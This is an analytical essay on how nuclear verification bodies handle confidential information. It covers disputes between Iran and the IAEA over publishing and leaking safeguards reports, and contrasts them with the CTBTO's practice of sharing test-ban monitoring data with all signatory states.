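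The Statute provides a better argument. The Board's duty to report non-compliance to all members and to the General Assembly would mean little if the state at fault could veto any account of the evidence. Paragraph 19 of the model safeguards agreement supports this argument, because it lets the Board make the same reports when the IAEA cannot verify that a state has not diverted material. The Board reached that conclusion about Iran in June 2025, when it also found Iran in non-compliance. GOV/2026/8 also states repeatedly that the agency cannot verify what happened to the material.

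This argument justifies telling the world that a state has broken the rules and giving the main reasons, but it is less convincing for publishing a list of which routine inspections took place in which month. The Statute requires the Board to inform governments and UN bodies, not to publish every quarterly report on the internet. The finding of June 2025 also cannot explain why Iran was already protesting against publication in 2021.

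The Board might also rely on its long practice of derestricting reports. Under the rules of treaty interpretation, later practice carries weight when it shows that the parties agree on what the treaty means. The parties here are Iran and the IAEA, and Iran has objected in writing since at least 2021. The practice shows what other governments on the Board are willing to do, but not that Iran accepts it.

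Iran complained in 2021 that the Security Council released the reports it received from the IAEA before the IAEA's Board had decided to release them. When this happens, the Board's decision has little practical effect, but the Council's releases do not show that the IAEA had a right to publish.

On the wording alone, Iran has the better case that detailed reports need its consent. But the Board's position better fits the purpose of the rules, at least after a finding of non-compliance, because a veto would protect the state that the rules are meant to hold to account. The model agreement provides for arbitration of most disputes about its interpretation, but in its letter Iran instead proposes talks with the Secretariat and a possible commission on confidentiality. Without a ruling, the Board's majority can keep publishing over Iran's objection that publication is a breach.

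### What a summary in effective kilograms would hide

If the IAEA followed Code 5 strictly, it would express Iran's uranium in effective kilograms. Paragraph 104 of the model agreement defines the unit. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the number of effective kilograms is the mass in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, written as a fraction. For plutonium it is simply the mass. Iran's stock enriched up to 60% therefore comes to:

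440.9 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 158.7 effective kilograms

This treats all the material as enriched to the full 60%, so it is an upper limit. Very different stocks produce the same result:

| Material | Mass (kg) | Effective kilograms | Uranium-235 content (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium at 60% | 440.9 | 158.7 | 264.5 |
| Uranium at 20% | 3,968 | 158.7 | 794 |
| Uranium at 5% | 63,490 | 158.7 | 3,174 |
| Plutonium | 158.7 | 158.7 | none |

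The 5% uranium would be roughly enough to fill the core of a large power reactor. The 60% uranium would need little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. The stock at 20% contains three times as much uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, so it could eventually supply more weapons, but it would need considerably more enrichment first. A government could not use the figure of 158.7 to estimate how much time it has to respond.

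Code 5 also allows the IAEA to publish the "types" of material, which would at least distinguish uranium from plutonium. The types might not distinguish the 60% stock from the 20% stock, because the IAEA classes all uranium enriched to 20% or more as highly enriched.

The effective kilogram has some value as a summary. Most of Iran's enriched uranium was in the form of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process. If all of this material is counted at the upper limit of its enrichment level, the 9,040.5 kilograms amount to about 182 effective kilograms. The 60% material makes up less than 5% of the mass but about 87% of the effective kilograms. A total in effective kilograms therefore gives a better idea of the danger than a total in ordinary kilograms, which is mostly low-enriched uranium. Neither total shows how the stock is divided among enrichment levels.

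A single figure would also obscure how much the IAEA knows. A reader who saw only "158.7 effective kilograms" might assume that inspectors had recently counted the material. In GOV/2026/8 the agency said that its estimate applied to June 2025 and that it could not give the stockpile's current size, composition or whereabouts. It also distinguished the quantity inspectors had verified from the quantity they had estimated. The agency aims to detect the diversion of enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon within one month, but it had been without access for more than eight months.

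These omissions matter most to people outside the Board. Board members can receive the details in confidence, but the public, independent experts and governments without access to GovAtom would have only the summary. They would find it hard to judge a politician's claim that Iran was weeks away from a bomb, or that there was nothing to worry about.

Iran has legitimate reasons to prefer the shorter version. Regular figures for each enrichment level let outsiders calculate an operating plant's output and estimate how well its centrifuges perform. Outsiders could have done this with the earlier quarterly figures, but they can't with the frozen figures of 2025 and 2026. A summary offers less protection against attack, because Code 5 itself permits the IAEA to name the facilities that contain nuclear material, and those names would be more useful to an attacker than the enrichment of the uranium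 inside. The description of traffic at the Isfahan tunnels is a more plausible security concern, although any state capable of bombing them probably has its own satellite images.

### Evidence that the accused state may not see

Publishing a report does not necessarily reveal the evidence behind it. GOV/2025/25 was based on "all safeguards-relevant information available to the Agency", which doesn't specify who supplied the information. In its *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General*, published through the IAEA, Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna denied that there was credible evidence against Iran. A state that hasn't received the underlying documents can still dispute a report's conclusions, but it can't properly examine the evidence in those documents.

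In 2008, the IAEA's Director General reported to the Board on documents that suggested Iran had worked on uranium conversion, high-explosives tests and a missile re-entry vehicle that might carry a nuclear warhead. Much of the information came from other governments. The IAEA showed or described some of it to Iran, but it had received much of the material only in electronic form and did not have permission to hand over copies. Iran called the documents forgeries. The IAEA considered them detailed and generally consistent with one another, and wanted a fuller answer from Iran.

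Both positions were understandable. A file's layout or date can expose an informant, and the government that supplied the file may then refuse to help again. But consistency among documents is weak protection against a careful forger. The accused state may be the only party that can spot a wrong job title or a letter number its ministry never used, and it needs the original or a good copy to do so.

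The question returned in 2013 and 2014, when the Secretariat explained to the Board how it evaluates each state as a whole instead of facility by facility. Russia led the criticism, partly because it was concerned that intelligence from rival governments could influence the evaluation of a state and the number of inspections there. The Secretariat responded with a long supplementary document in 2014, and the General Conference has since welcomed its clarifications. The Secretariat still uses all the relevant information it has, and the IAEA lists validating that information as a continuing task for its staff. Validation can expose a crude fake, but the accused state still has to rely on the judgement of officials who have seen evidence that the state has not seen.

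The IAEA can avoid the problem when it has its own evidence or evidence that anyone can buy. In February 2026 it wrote to Iran about the traffic at Isfahan, cited commercial satellite images and asked to inspect the tunnels. Iran could have bought similar images and offered an explanation, but it replied that the site had come under illegal attack and that normal safeguards were not possible under the circumstances.

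A confidential tip can also lead to evidence that the IAEA is free to disclose to the suspected state. If another government reports a secret workshop, inspectors can ask to visit it and take samples, and the agency can then show the state the results without revealing who sent the tip. If the state refuses the visit, the IAEA may have nothing to put before the Board except the refusal and a file that it cannot show the state.

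## Leaks of IAEA reports and what could be done about them

The Board decides when a report on Iran becomes public, but by then news agencies usually have it. On 5 June 2020 they had it within minutes. Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's ambassador to the international organizations in Vienna, complained that Western agencies had published excerpts almost as soon as Board members received the text. Confidentiality at the IAEA was "absolutely not working", he said, according to TASS's *Iranian report leak reveals lack of confidentiality in IAEA*. The excerpts contained the main findings. Iran had almost eight times as much enriched uranium as the 2015 nuclear deal allowed, and it had kept inspectors out of two places that might hold undeclared material. (In that deal, Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions.)

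The December 2020 leak included information that Iran itself had given the IAEA. In a letter on 2 December, Iran told the agency that it planned to install three more groups of advanced centrifuges at Natanz. The IAEA reported this to member states, and Reuters had the news by 4 December. Iran's ambassador, Kazem Gharibabadi, wrote on Twitter that the report was in the media before Board members could even track it down, according to *Iran urges IAEA to ensure confidentiality of safeguards info after report leaked* (2020) by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

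Leaks of this kind began at least 15 years earlier. In 2005 a blog posted the full text of a restricted report by Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, three days before the Board met to discuss it. The post is still online as *IAEA Director-General's Confidential Report on Iran, November 18, 2005*. On 8 November 2011 journalists described a report on Iran's past weapons research, as in Global Issues' *IRAN* (2011). The Board derestricted that report ten days later, according to the stamp on the public copy from the IAEA (2011).

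The Associated Press and Reuters both saw a new IAEA report on 13 November 2026, the day it was circulated, according to the AP's story on Boston 25 News and Reuters' account in CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*. The report mentioned a letter in which Iran stressed the importance of confidentiality, so the press learned of that letter too. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) described the November report before its full text was public, although the September report was already public by then.

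All these documents were written for governments and are not inspectors' files. The Board often publishes them within days, so a same-day leak may make them public only a week or so early. But during that week journalists choose which passages the public sees, and outsiders cannot check those passages against the full text. The state under inspection also has to answer news stories before it has answered the Board.

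### Who can open the reports

According to Iran, GovAtom, the members' website for these reports, had more than 1,000 users. Iran said in its 2021 letter, which the IAEA circulated as INFCIRC/954, that some of them had left their countries' missions in Vienna but still had working accounts. Iran's user figure is the only one available, but it is plausible because it comes to five or six users per member state.

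The reports have so many readers that it is hard to find out who leaked one. In its letter, Iran did not name anyone and said only that the reports get out either through the website or through the governments that use it.

Cutting the number of readers would help less than one might expect. Suppose each of 1,000 users had a 1-in-200 chance of passing on a given report, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak would be:

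1 − 0.995^1000 = 99.3%

If only the 35 Board members had access, and they held a proportional share of the accounts, about 194 users would remain. The chance of a leak would then be:

1 − 0.995^194 = 62%

The 1-in-200 figure is invented, and real leakers do not act at random. A government may leak a report to publicize the findings. The governments most involved on both sides of the dispute over Iran sit on the Board and would keep their access.

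### Iran's complaints before 2021

Iran made much the same complaint in *Communication dated 12 September 2005 from the Permanent Mission* (2005), which the IAEA circulated as INFCIRC/657. Iran said that the Director General's reports always reached the Western media before the Board met, and that confidential information about military sites had also become public. It asked the IAEA to bear in mind that Israel or "terrorist opposition groups" might attack its nuclear facilities.

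In one of the leaks it listed, the media obtained a report on Iran's plutonium research before its author, the head of the Department of Safeguards, presented it to the Board in June 2005. The report was probably Goldschmidt's *Statement of the DDG-SG In the June 2005 Board of Governors' Meeting* (2005), which is now publicly available online with "HIGHLY CONFIDENTIAL" at the top.

The paper's best example of harm from a leak concerns environmental samples. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at the pilot enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran said the plant could not have produced them and that they had come from abroad on used centrifuge parts. By Iran's account, the media had this confidential information immediately, while the technical analysis was still under way. After almost two years of work, the IAEA reported that the evidence tended to support a foreign origin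 for most of the particles. The leak had publicized a preliminary result that looked worse for Iran than the later one.

By 2012 Iran was also objecting to what outsiders could do with the figures in IAEA reports. In a note that the IAEA published in *Communications dated 18 March 2013 received from the Permanent Mission* (2013), Iran complained that the reports gave the number of centrifuges and the amounts of material going in and coming out. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, was posting the reports with its own calculations almost as soon as they came out. Iran concluded that the institute had "real time access" to confidential safeguards information. Posting them that quickly suggests the institute got the reports early, but it does not show that the institute had any of the inspection data behind them.

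### The thirteen proposals of 2021

After the leak of December 2020, Gharibabadi said that Iran would soon take legal action. He blamed the amount of detail in the reports and the way the IAEA sent them to members, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*. Two months later he signed the letter with Iran's thirteen proposals. Nine of them would change how the IAEA writes, distributes or publishes reports, or how it handles complaints:

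| Remedy | What Iran proposed | What it would fix | Cost to members who judge compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less detail | Leave detailed inspection results out of reports and briefings | Each leak would reveal less | They would have to trust conclusions without seeing the figures |
| Fewer recipients, stricter handling | Send reports only to the Board; overhaul GovAtom; stamp reports "confidential"; secure the Security Council's copies; remind members of their duties and investigate breaches | Fewer people could leak a report, and those who did would run more risk | Members outside the Board would lose the evidence |
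| Publication by consent | Publish reports on Iran only if Iran agrees | Official releases that Iran considers unlawful | Small for governments that have copies; large for outside experts and the public |
| Independent complaints body | Create a Confidentiality Commission and a procedure for complaints about current and former staff | The Secretariat would not be the only judge of its own conduct | Small, if reporting continues during a dispute |

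The other four proposals ask for talks with the Secretariat, a briefing and a visit for Iranian officials, regular briefings for member states, and a section on confidentiality in the IAEA's annual report.

Including less detail in reports would be the most reliable protection against leaks, because nobody can leak a figure that is not in the report. It would also do the most damage to the work of the Board, which itself asked for detailed figures on Iran's uranium in November 2025. Delaying preliminary laboratory results would have spared Iran the early stories about the particles at Natanz, but the Board would have waited almost two years to learn of a possible violation.

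Iran has not always wanted shorter reports either. In 2005 it complained that the IAEA had not properly told the Board and the public about visits to military sites where, in Iran's view, inspectors had disproved the allegations against it. In 2012 it said the latest report neglected its letters and explanations. Removing inspection results from the reports would also remove results that help Iran.

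Some of the stricter handling would have little effect on members. The IAEA could close the accounts of people who have left their missions without cutting off anyone who needs the reports. Restricting reports to the Board would affect members more, because about 145 of them would have to rely on what Board members chose to tell them. The Statute does, however, require the Board to report non-compliance to every member.

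The "confidential" stamp could also give Iran a veto over publication, even if the Board rejected its separate proposal for one. Iran interprets the 1997 regime as already giving it control over the declassification of any document that the IAEA classifies at Iran's request. Under that interpretation, Iran would gain the veto if the stamp counted as this kind of classification.

Letting a state veto a report's publication would not stop leaks, because they happen before publication. It would make leaks more valuable, because if Iran refused consent, the excerpts in the press would be the only public account of the report, and readers could not check them against the full text.

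Iran's complaints have drawn some sympathy. According to its 2005 paper, ElBaradei shared the concern and told staff to observe confidentiality, with no visible results. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, also expressed concern. In December 2020 Ulyanov called Gharibabadi's suggestion of stronger protection a "good idea" but asked whether it would help.

The IAEA circulated the 2021 letter without comment. Reports on Iran are still detailed, and the Board still publishes them over Iran's objections, which amounts to rejecting the two proposals that would restrict the Board most. When Iran raised confidentiality again in November 2026, the IAEA replied in writing that it would protect all confidential information. The press was quoting that assurance a day later, for example in The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear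 material from peaceful activity*.

### A commission to hear complaints

Iran's model for an independent body is the Confidentiality Commission of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which monitors compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Commission has 20 seats. Each member state may nominate one candidate, and the conference of all member states appoints the members, who may serve up to three consecutive two-year terms. They serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. According to the OPCW, the members elected for 2023 to 2025 included an Iranian, a Russian and a Ukrainian.

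The Commission may consider disputes between a member state and the organization over a breach of confidentiality. The conference can also refer disputes to it, and two member states can choose it to settle a dispute between them. When it began in 1997, the Commission asked for a registry outside the OPCW Secretariat to handle its cases, because OPCW staff might appear to have a conflict of interest in disputes about their own organization. It recommended the international bureau of the Permanent Court of Arbitration.

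The Commission has probably never heard a real case. It practised its response to a dispute at one meeting (OPCW, 2016) and ran another simulation two years later, when the organization's deputy head said that it was ready "if called upon" (OPCW, 2018). The organization's news page on the *Confidentiality Commission* lists elections, reviews of procedure and exercises, but no disputes. This is not proof, because a body that deals with secrets might not announce a case. Still, there is no public record from which to judge how well the Commission would work.

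A similar commission at the IAEA would be a good way to handle complaints that an official had disclosed a secret. Iran has made such complaints about Olli Heinonen, a former head of the Department of Safeguards, but did not say in its 2021 letter what he had allegedly revealed. An independent commission could ask Iran for details and hear Heinonen's side.

A leak from a diplomat to a journalist is harder to deal with. The OPCW's rules let two states bring a dispute to the commission if both agree, but a government that had leaked a report would have little reason to do so. The conference could refer the matter instead, but the commission would still have to find out who was responsible, which would be difficult because journalists protect their sources.

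### The secret arrangement for Parchin

The opposite problem arose in 2015, when the IAEA refused to share a document that others wanted to see. On 14 July, the IAEA and Iran agreed on a plan to settle old questions about whether Iran had worked on nuclear weapons. They published the plan, but not two separate arrangements for carrying it out. One covered Parchin, a military site where the IAEA suspected past weapons-related experiments.

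Members of the US Congress, which was then reviewing the nuclear deal, demanded both texts. The IAEA replied that it had hundreds of such technical arrangements with states and could not publish them (McIntosh, 2015, *Access to IAEA Agreements With Iran Gets Controversial*). Yukiya Amano, then Director General, went to Washington on 5 August but would not show senators the texts. In *IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano’s Statement to Media After Meeting U.S. Senators* (2015), he described confidentiality as his legal obligation and argued that no country would share information with the IAEA again if he broke it.

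The US government did not press him for the documents. HuffPost reported that Wendy Sherman, one of its lead negotiators, had seen provisional versions but not the final ones, and that she defended the refusal as normal practice. *No, Iran is Not Allowed to Inspect Itself* (Hibbs and Shea, 2015) explained that Iran was free to share its own information and had given the American negotiators details of the plan. But Iran's negotiators insisted on keeping important parts of the plan confidential, and members of Iran's parliament also took up the issue, according to *Iran Debates the IAEA Roadmap* (Gerami, 2015).

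Senator Ben Cardin said the meeting with Amano had helped but was "not a substitute for seeing the document", according to RFE/RL (2015). Two weeks later the Associated Press published what it said was a draft of the Parchin arrangement and reported that Iran would use its own inspectors there. According to a copy Fox News later obtained, Iran would provide photographs, videos and environmental samples, "taking into account military concerns" (*Copy of Iran side deal backs reports Tehran would have major role* (2016)).

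Hibbs and Shea, the second of whom had worked in IAEA safeguards, thought the reports misleading. They had not seen the final arrangement, but they described a procedure that would have been sound:

- IAEA inspectors choose the places to sample and watch closely while Iranian staff wipe the surfaces.
- The IAEA brings sampling kits that its own laboratory has prepared.
- Each side takes a set of samples home for analysis, and a third set stays under joint seal in case the results conflict.
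- The IAEA sends some of its samples to laboratories in other countries without saying where they came from.

If this was what the two sides had agreed, the claim that Iran would inspect itself was wrong, but the critics had a much better case if Iranian staff took the samples without inspectors present. The leaked wording in the Fox News story did not settle which was the case. The Washington Times (2015) reported that Amano called the arrangements "technically sound" but again declined to publish them. He had to ask his critics to trust him about a document when a possibly outdated draft of it was already in the news.

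Amano was right that releasing the text on his own authority would have broken his promise to Iran. But the IAEA and Iran could have agreed in advance on a public description of the sampling method, including who would take the samples and whether an inspector would be in the room. Those facts would hardly have endangered Parchin, and they would have let other governments judge the quality of the evidence.

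### Did confidential data help the attackers?

Iran had warned for 20 years that careless disclosure could help someone attack its facilities. Israel and then the United States attacked them in June 2025, but that does not show that the attackers relied on IAEA information.

On 10 June 2025, three days before the first strikes, an Iranian news agency quoted an unnamed intelligence source who said captured Israeli documents showed the IAEA passing Iran's confidential letters to Israel (TASS, *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*). The report also alleged that the IAEA had given Israel the names of scientists who were later assassinated. In July an adviser to the speaker of Iran's parliament accused Grossi of sharing scientists' names (Shafaq News, *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel*, 2025). These are serious charges, but one unnamed source and a politician's repetition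 of the claim about names are weak support for them.

Iran's official letters from the days of the attacks are more informative, and none of them mentions leaked inspection data. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, wrote to Grossi on 13, 19, 21 and 22 June. In the letters, which are in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), he blames the IAEA for ignoring Iran's warnings and failing to condemn Israel. He also criticizes Grossi for saying publicly that it would take a "very, very destructive force" to affect Iran's facilities. Eslami accused Grossi of being an accomplice, so politeness cannot explain why he didn't mention leaks.

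Iran International's *Iran says strikes on nuclear sites undermined UN watchdog’s credibility* (2025) reports a more specific claim that Eslami made in November 2025. He said that the first site the attackers struck was a plant making fuel plates for a research reactor, and that only the IAEA had information about its location. This cannot be literally true, since Iranians built the plant and worked there. Israel could have learned the location from one of them or from its own surveillance. To support the accusation, Iran would need to show that the attackers used a detail found only in IAEA files.

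The leaks to the press are an even less likely source. The United States sits on the Board and receives the reports officially, and Israel is an IAEA member, so neither needed a journalist to obtain them. If the reports helped the attackers at all, it was because they were distributed to governments, and keeping them from the media would not have prevented that. Limiting reports to the Board might have kept them from Israel, but not from the United States.

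Iran raised the danger again in November 2026. On 6 November the US State Department offered up to $20 million and possible relocation for information about Iran's nuclear facilities, equipment and personnel, including academics, according to UNN's *United States is offering up to $20 million for information*. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, asked the UN and Grossi to condemn the offer, according to The Straits Times' *Iran slams US’ ‘repugnant’ $25 million reward for nuclear info* (the headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars). He said the offer could expose scientists to assassination and sabotage. He also asked Grossi to keep inspection data out of the hands of intelligence services and to take the matter to the Board, according to UA.News' *Iran urges UN and IAEA to condemn US reward*.

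The reward gives Iran a better reason for concern than the earlier accusations, because an inspector or former official could know things the US government would pay a great deal to learn. The offer suggests that Washington still lacks some of the information it wants, even though it receives every report. But it is not evidence that anyone at the IAEA has sold information.

### Leaks and Iran's cooperation

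Iran's cooperation with inspectors sometimes increased after the worst leaks, which suggests that leaks did not drive its decisions about inspections. Iran began applying the Additional Protocol in December 2003, the year of the Natanz samples. It did so again in January 2016, five months after the Parchin draft appeared in the press, because the nuclear deal required it. Leaks may still have made Iranian officials less willing to volunteer information, but that would be hard to detect from outside.

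The large reduction came in June 2025, after the attacks. One day after the ceasefire with Israel, Iran's parliament voted 221 to 0 to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. At the time, Iran accused Grossi of bias and of failing to condemn the strikes, according to Iran International. The allegation about scientists' names was also circulating and may have made the decision easier to defend at home.

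Iran has also typically retaliated against critical Board resolutions by expanding its nuclear work or restricting inspectors, according to a Reuters report carried by Asharq Al-Awsat. The timing of Iran's decisions therefore fits attacks and hostile resolutions much better than leaks, which have continued through periods of both good and poor cooperation.

In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that talks on resuming inspections could not proceed while the US president was threatening further attacks. Iran's complaint about confidentiality concerned the reward. Protecting the reports better would remove one of Iran's grievances but would not meet its condition for letting the inspectors back in.

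## Sending test-ban monitoring data to every member state

Every state that has signed the test-ban treaty can get the CTBTO's sensor recordings, the IDC's analysis of them, and free software for checking that analysis. At the IAEA, by contrast, governments argue over how much of the evidence they should see.

### From a station to a national data centre

Waves from an underground explosion spread through the Earth and reach the nearest seismic stations within minutes. Each station records the ground's movement digitally, adds a digital signature that would reveal tampering, and sends the result to the IDC in Vienna. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, which contains the technical rules, requires the 50 primary seismic stations to transmit continuously. The 120 auxiliary stations send data when the IDC requests it. A host country may send the data directly or through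 its national data centre, the office that handles treaty data for its government.

The IDC's computers pick out signals, group those that seem to come from one event, and estimate its time, place and size. They repeat the work as more data arrive. Analysts then remove false events, add missed ones and correct the rest.

| What members can receive | What goes into it | Target time after the event |
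|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Recordings before any analysis | Almost immediately from primary stations |
| First automatic event list | Mainly primary seismic and hydroacoustic signals | 2 hours |
| Second automatic event list | Adds auxiliary seismic and infrasound signals | 6 hours |
| Third automatic event list | Adds data that arrived late | 12 hours |
| Reviewed Event Bulletin | The analysts' corrected list | 2 days |
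| Screened event bulletin | The reviewed events with the results of event screening | After the reviewed bulletin |

These targets are consistent with an early CTBTO promise, in *CTBT offers signatory states additional benefits*, to provide event lists within 2 to 48 hours. The two-day target is meant for when the treaty is in force, and routine bulletins may take longer while the system operates provisionally.

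Radioactive evidence arrives later because the wind must first carry it to a station. A particle station typically draws air through a filter for a day, lets the filter sit for a second day while short-lived natural radioactivity fades, and measures what remains on the third.

Members therefore see drafts that the IDC knows contain mistakes. They will soon also see the computer-made bulletin from which analysts will start their review. According to the CTBTO, Working Group B agreed in 2025 that authorized users should get it. Releasing such drafts to the public would be risky, because a two-hour list can include an event that never happened. Specialists can allow for such errors, and a government that fears a test nearby may prefer to get a list early even if it contains mistakes.

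### How event screening works

Most of the events in the bulletins are earthquakes. Event screening sets aside those that look natural, or man-made but non-nuclear, so that states can concentrate on the rest. Depth is one test. Nobody can bury a bomb 50 kilometres down, so an event that clearly happened at that depth was natural. Another test compares the waves that pass through the Earth's interior with those that travel along its surface. If an earthquake and an explosion produce equally strong interior waves, the earthquake usually produces stronger surface waves.

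The Protocol requires the bulletin to show numerically how far each event meets or fails the criteria. The IDC must also allow for regional differences, because seismic waves travel differently through different rock. Screening never identifies an event as nuclear, and the events left after screening may be shallow earthquakes, mine blasts or bombs. Screening could also wrongly remove a real test, and a state that read only the screened bulletin would miss it. A state with the reviewed bulletin and the raw data can check for such errors.

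States can also ask the IDC to filter events by their own criteria, and the IDC must do so regularly, automatically and free of charge. A government might, for example, ask for every shallow event within 100 kilometres of a neighbour's old test site, however small. The Protocol treats the output as a product of the requesting state, so the IDC doesn't appear to endorse one member's suspicion of another. The output probably also stays private, because other members' right of access covers the IDC's products.

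### The North Korean test of October 2006

North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006, at 01:35 Universal Time. The yield was about 0.7 kilotons, below the 1 kiloton the network was designed to detect. Signatories received the first automatic estimate of the explosion's time, place and magnitude in less than two hours, and the analysts' bulletin two days later.

Tibor Tóth, then head of the CTBTO's Secretariat, wrote that twenty stations had picked up the test, although only 60% of the system was complete. His comment is printed in Johnson (2009), *Unfinished Business*, a history of the treaty negotiations.

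The evidence that the explosion was nuclear came about two weeks after the test, when a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada measured unusual amounts of radioactive xenon. Wind calculations showed that the gas could have come from North Korea.

North Korea's second test, in 2009, registered at 61 seismic stations, but no radionuclide station detected anything from it. Member states had a good location, but they had to judge whether the explosion was nuclear from the seismic waves, North Korea's announcement and whatever else they knew.

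### What the treaty requires

Article IV of the treaty, reprinted in the CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), gives all parties a right to the data. The organization must make "all data, both raw and processed" available to them and give them "equal, open, convenient and timely access" to everything it stores. Parties have an equal right of verification whatever their technical or financial means. The organization pays for the standard products, and states pay for anything extra they want.

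Article II.6 limits what the organization may collect and reveal. The organization must work in the least intrusive way that allows it to do its job, request only the information it needs, and take "every precaution" to protect confidential information about civil and military activities and facilities. The wording resembles paragraph 5 of the IAEA's model agreement, but the test-ban treaty makes sharing the default, with confidentiality as an exception.

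Article IV makes the duty to share data subject to the duty to protect information about facilities, which could in principle justify withholding data from members. A record of an earthquake would probably reveal no secrets, though an air sample might reveal a little about the emissions of a nearby reactor or medical isotope factory. Inspectors could learn far more, so the clause will matter mainly for on-site inspections.

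Article II.7 requires states to treat as confidential, and handle specially, the information they receive "in confidence" from the organization, and to use it only in connection with their rights and obligations under the treaty. It is unclear whether every seismic recording arrives in confidence. Article IV suggests that it does, because it makes each state responsible for using monitoring data in accordance with Article II.7, but it also says that the treaty does not restrict the international exchange of data for scientific purposes. Article II.7 covers only what a state receives from the organization, so a host state that publishes its own station's recordings does not breach it.

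The test-ban treaty would let a state that believed another had misused the data complain to a 51-member Executive Council. The Council would have to consider concerns about "abuse of the rights established by this Treaty" and could ask the state responsible to put things right, but it will not exist until the treaty enters into force. At the IAEA, Iran has had to press for a new body to hear complaints about leaks.

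The Protocol makes states responsible for final judgements about the nature of any event, and the IDC's products are "without prejudice" to those judgements. The IDC can therefore report a shallow magnitude 4 event that failed its screening tests, but it cannot announce that a country has broken the treaty. A state that suspects a violation can ask the other country for an explanation or, once the treaty is in force, request an inspection.

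### Access before the treaty is in force

All these rights belong to "States Parties", and there will be no States Parties until the treaty enters into force. The Preparatory Commission therefore adopted a decision on access at its seventh session, in November 1998. The one-page decision, the CTBTO's *Annex 9, Decision on access to IMS data and IDC products* (1998), applies for as long as the Commission exists. The CTBTO's *Draft decision on access to IMS data and IDC products* (1998) is dated four days earlier.

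Access to the data depends only on signing the treaty, so the United States kept it after its Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia kept it after revoking its ratification. This has kept the largest nuclear powers and their monitoring stations in the system. It has also removed a reason to ratify, since signatories already get one of the treaty's main practical benefits.

Each state chooses who may log in. According to the CTBTO's *Secure Web Portal*, a person can become a user only if a state's permanent mission or official contact point nominates them on a designation form. The portal gives users the monitoring data and IDC products, along with software, documentation and network performance figures. A government can nominate a university seismologist or a defence official. It is also the party most likely to know when a user changes jobs. Unless it tells the CTBTO, people who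 have left their posts could still have working accounts, as Iran alleged former diplomats did at the IAEA.

### Why members get the data and the public does not

The treaty does not explain why it gives states shared data rather than a verdict from the Secretariat, but its history suggests some reasons. The monitoring system began as an exchange of measurements. An international group of scientists started designing a worldwide seismic network in 1976, 18 years before the treaty negotiations opened. By the time they opened, there was a tested method for sharing data but no organization with the authority to judge anyone.

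The inspection procedure also made a verdict from the Secretariat less useful. Johnson reports that in August 1996 the United States accepted China's demand that at least 30 members of the Executive Council must vote for an inspection. Governments voting on whether to send inspectors into another country will want to examine the evidence. A formal finding of guilt by the Secretariat would have put pressure on them to approve the inspection, and a refusal would have damaged the Secretariat's standing.

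Some negotiators also distrusted evidence from powerful states. The treaty lets a country use its "national technical means", such as spy satellites and its own sensors, to check on others. Iran and other non-aligned states objected to this late in the talks. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired them, responded by putting on record the treaty's safeguards against abuse of such information. Shared data provide a further safeguard, whether or not the negotiators intended it. A government can check a rival's accusation by looking for the alleged explosion in recordings that the rival does not control.

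The reasons for not releasing the data to the public are less well documented. One was probably to give states an incentive to join. In its early publicity, the CTBTO presented access to the data as a benefit for signatories, and free publication would have given the same benefit to countries that refused to sign or pay. Another likely reason is that the early lists could have caused false alarms.

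The CTBTO's rules for outside scientists show that it considers some of its analysis more sensitive than its recordings. *Procedures for Access to IMS Data and IDC Products by Contractors* (2022) lets researchers working for the Secretariat use the recordings they need, but excludes bulletins with event screening and any products made for a specific verification case. The IAEA does roughly the reverse, publishing conclusions and protecting measurements. This difference makes sense because an IAEA measurement can expose a factory's secrets, while a seismic recording is mostly harmless until someone labels it a suspected explosion in a particular country.

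The drawback for the public is that it relies on governments to disclose what they learn. All signatories may know that the IDC could not screen out an event, and all may have diplomatic reasons to say nothing. A large explosion would not stay secret, because universities run many seismometers of their own, but a small explosion or a trace of xenon at a remote station might.

### Equal access and unequal means

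A state needs trained people and a working connection to use raw recordings, and some signatories had no working connection. In 2022 the CTBTO began a programme to give every signatory the means to use the data. Since then 13 states, about 7% of the 187 that had signed by the end of 2025, have opened or reactivated their accounts, and 17 have set up or revived national data centres. When the programme began, more than 20 years after the 1998 decision, those 13 states had equal access in principle but no active accounts.

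Money is only part of the explanation. The two countries that set up centres with the CTBTO's help in 2025 were Somalia and Latvia, and Latvia belongs to the European Union. A government that does not expect a nuclear test to affect it may see little reason to pay a seismologist to watch for one.

The CTBTO supplies a free software package called "NDC in a box", which includes the same version of the program for analysing radioactivity measurements that the IDC uses. In 2025 the CTBTO also installed computer equipment at centres in Djibouti, Eswatini, the Gambia, Solomon Islands and Yemen. It is now studying how much the new centres use the data, which is a better test than the number of installations because equipment does not help a centre if the only person trained to use it has left.

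States without their own experts can also rely on the IDC's. Under the Protocol, any state may request a free special study of an event, in which specialists try to improve on the standard estimates. The IDC is still preparing software for this service that compares the waves from a new event with those from earlier ones, since events in nearly the same place tend to produce similar waves. If the new waves closely match those of a known quarry blast, a small state has good reason not to worry.

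Even a well-run national data centre cannot match a major intelligence service. After the North Korean test of 2006, the United States collected its own air samples on 11 October and announced five days later that they contained radioactive debris from a nuclear explosion. Xenon from the test had not yet reached the monitoring station at Yellowknife, Canada, so for several days other states had to rely on the US statement that the explosion was nuclear.

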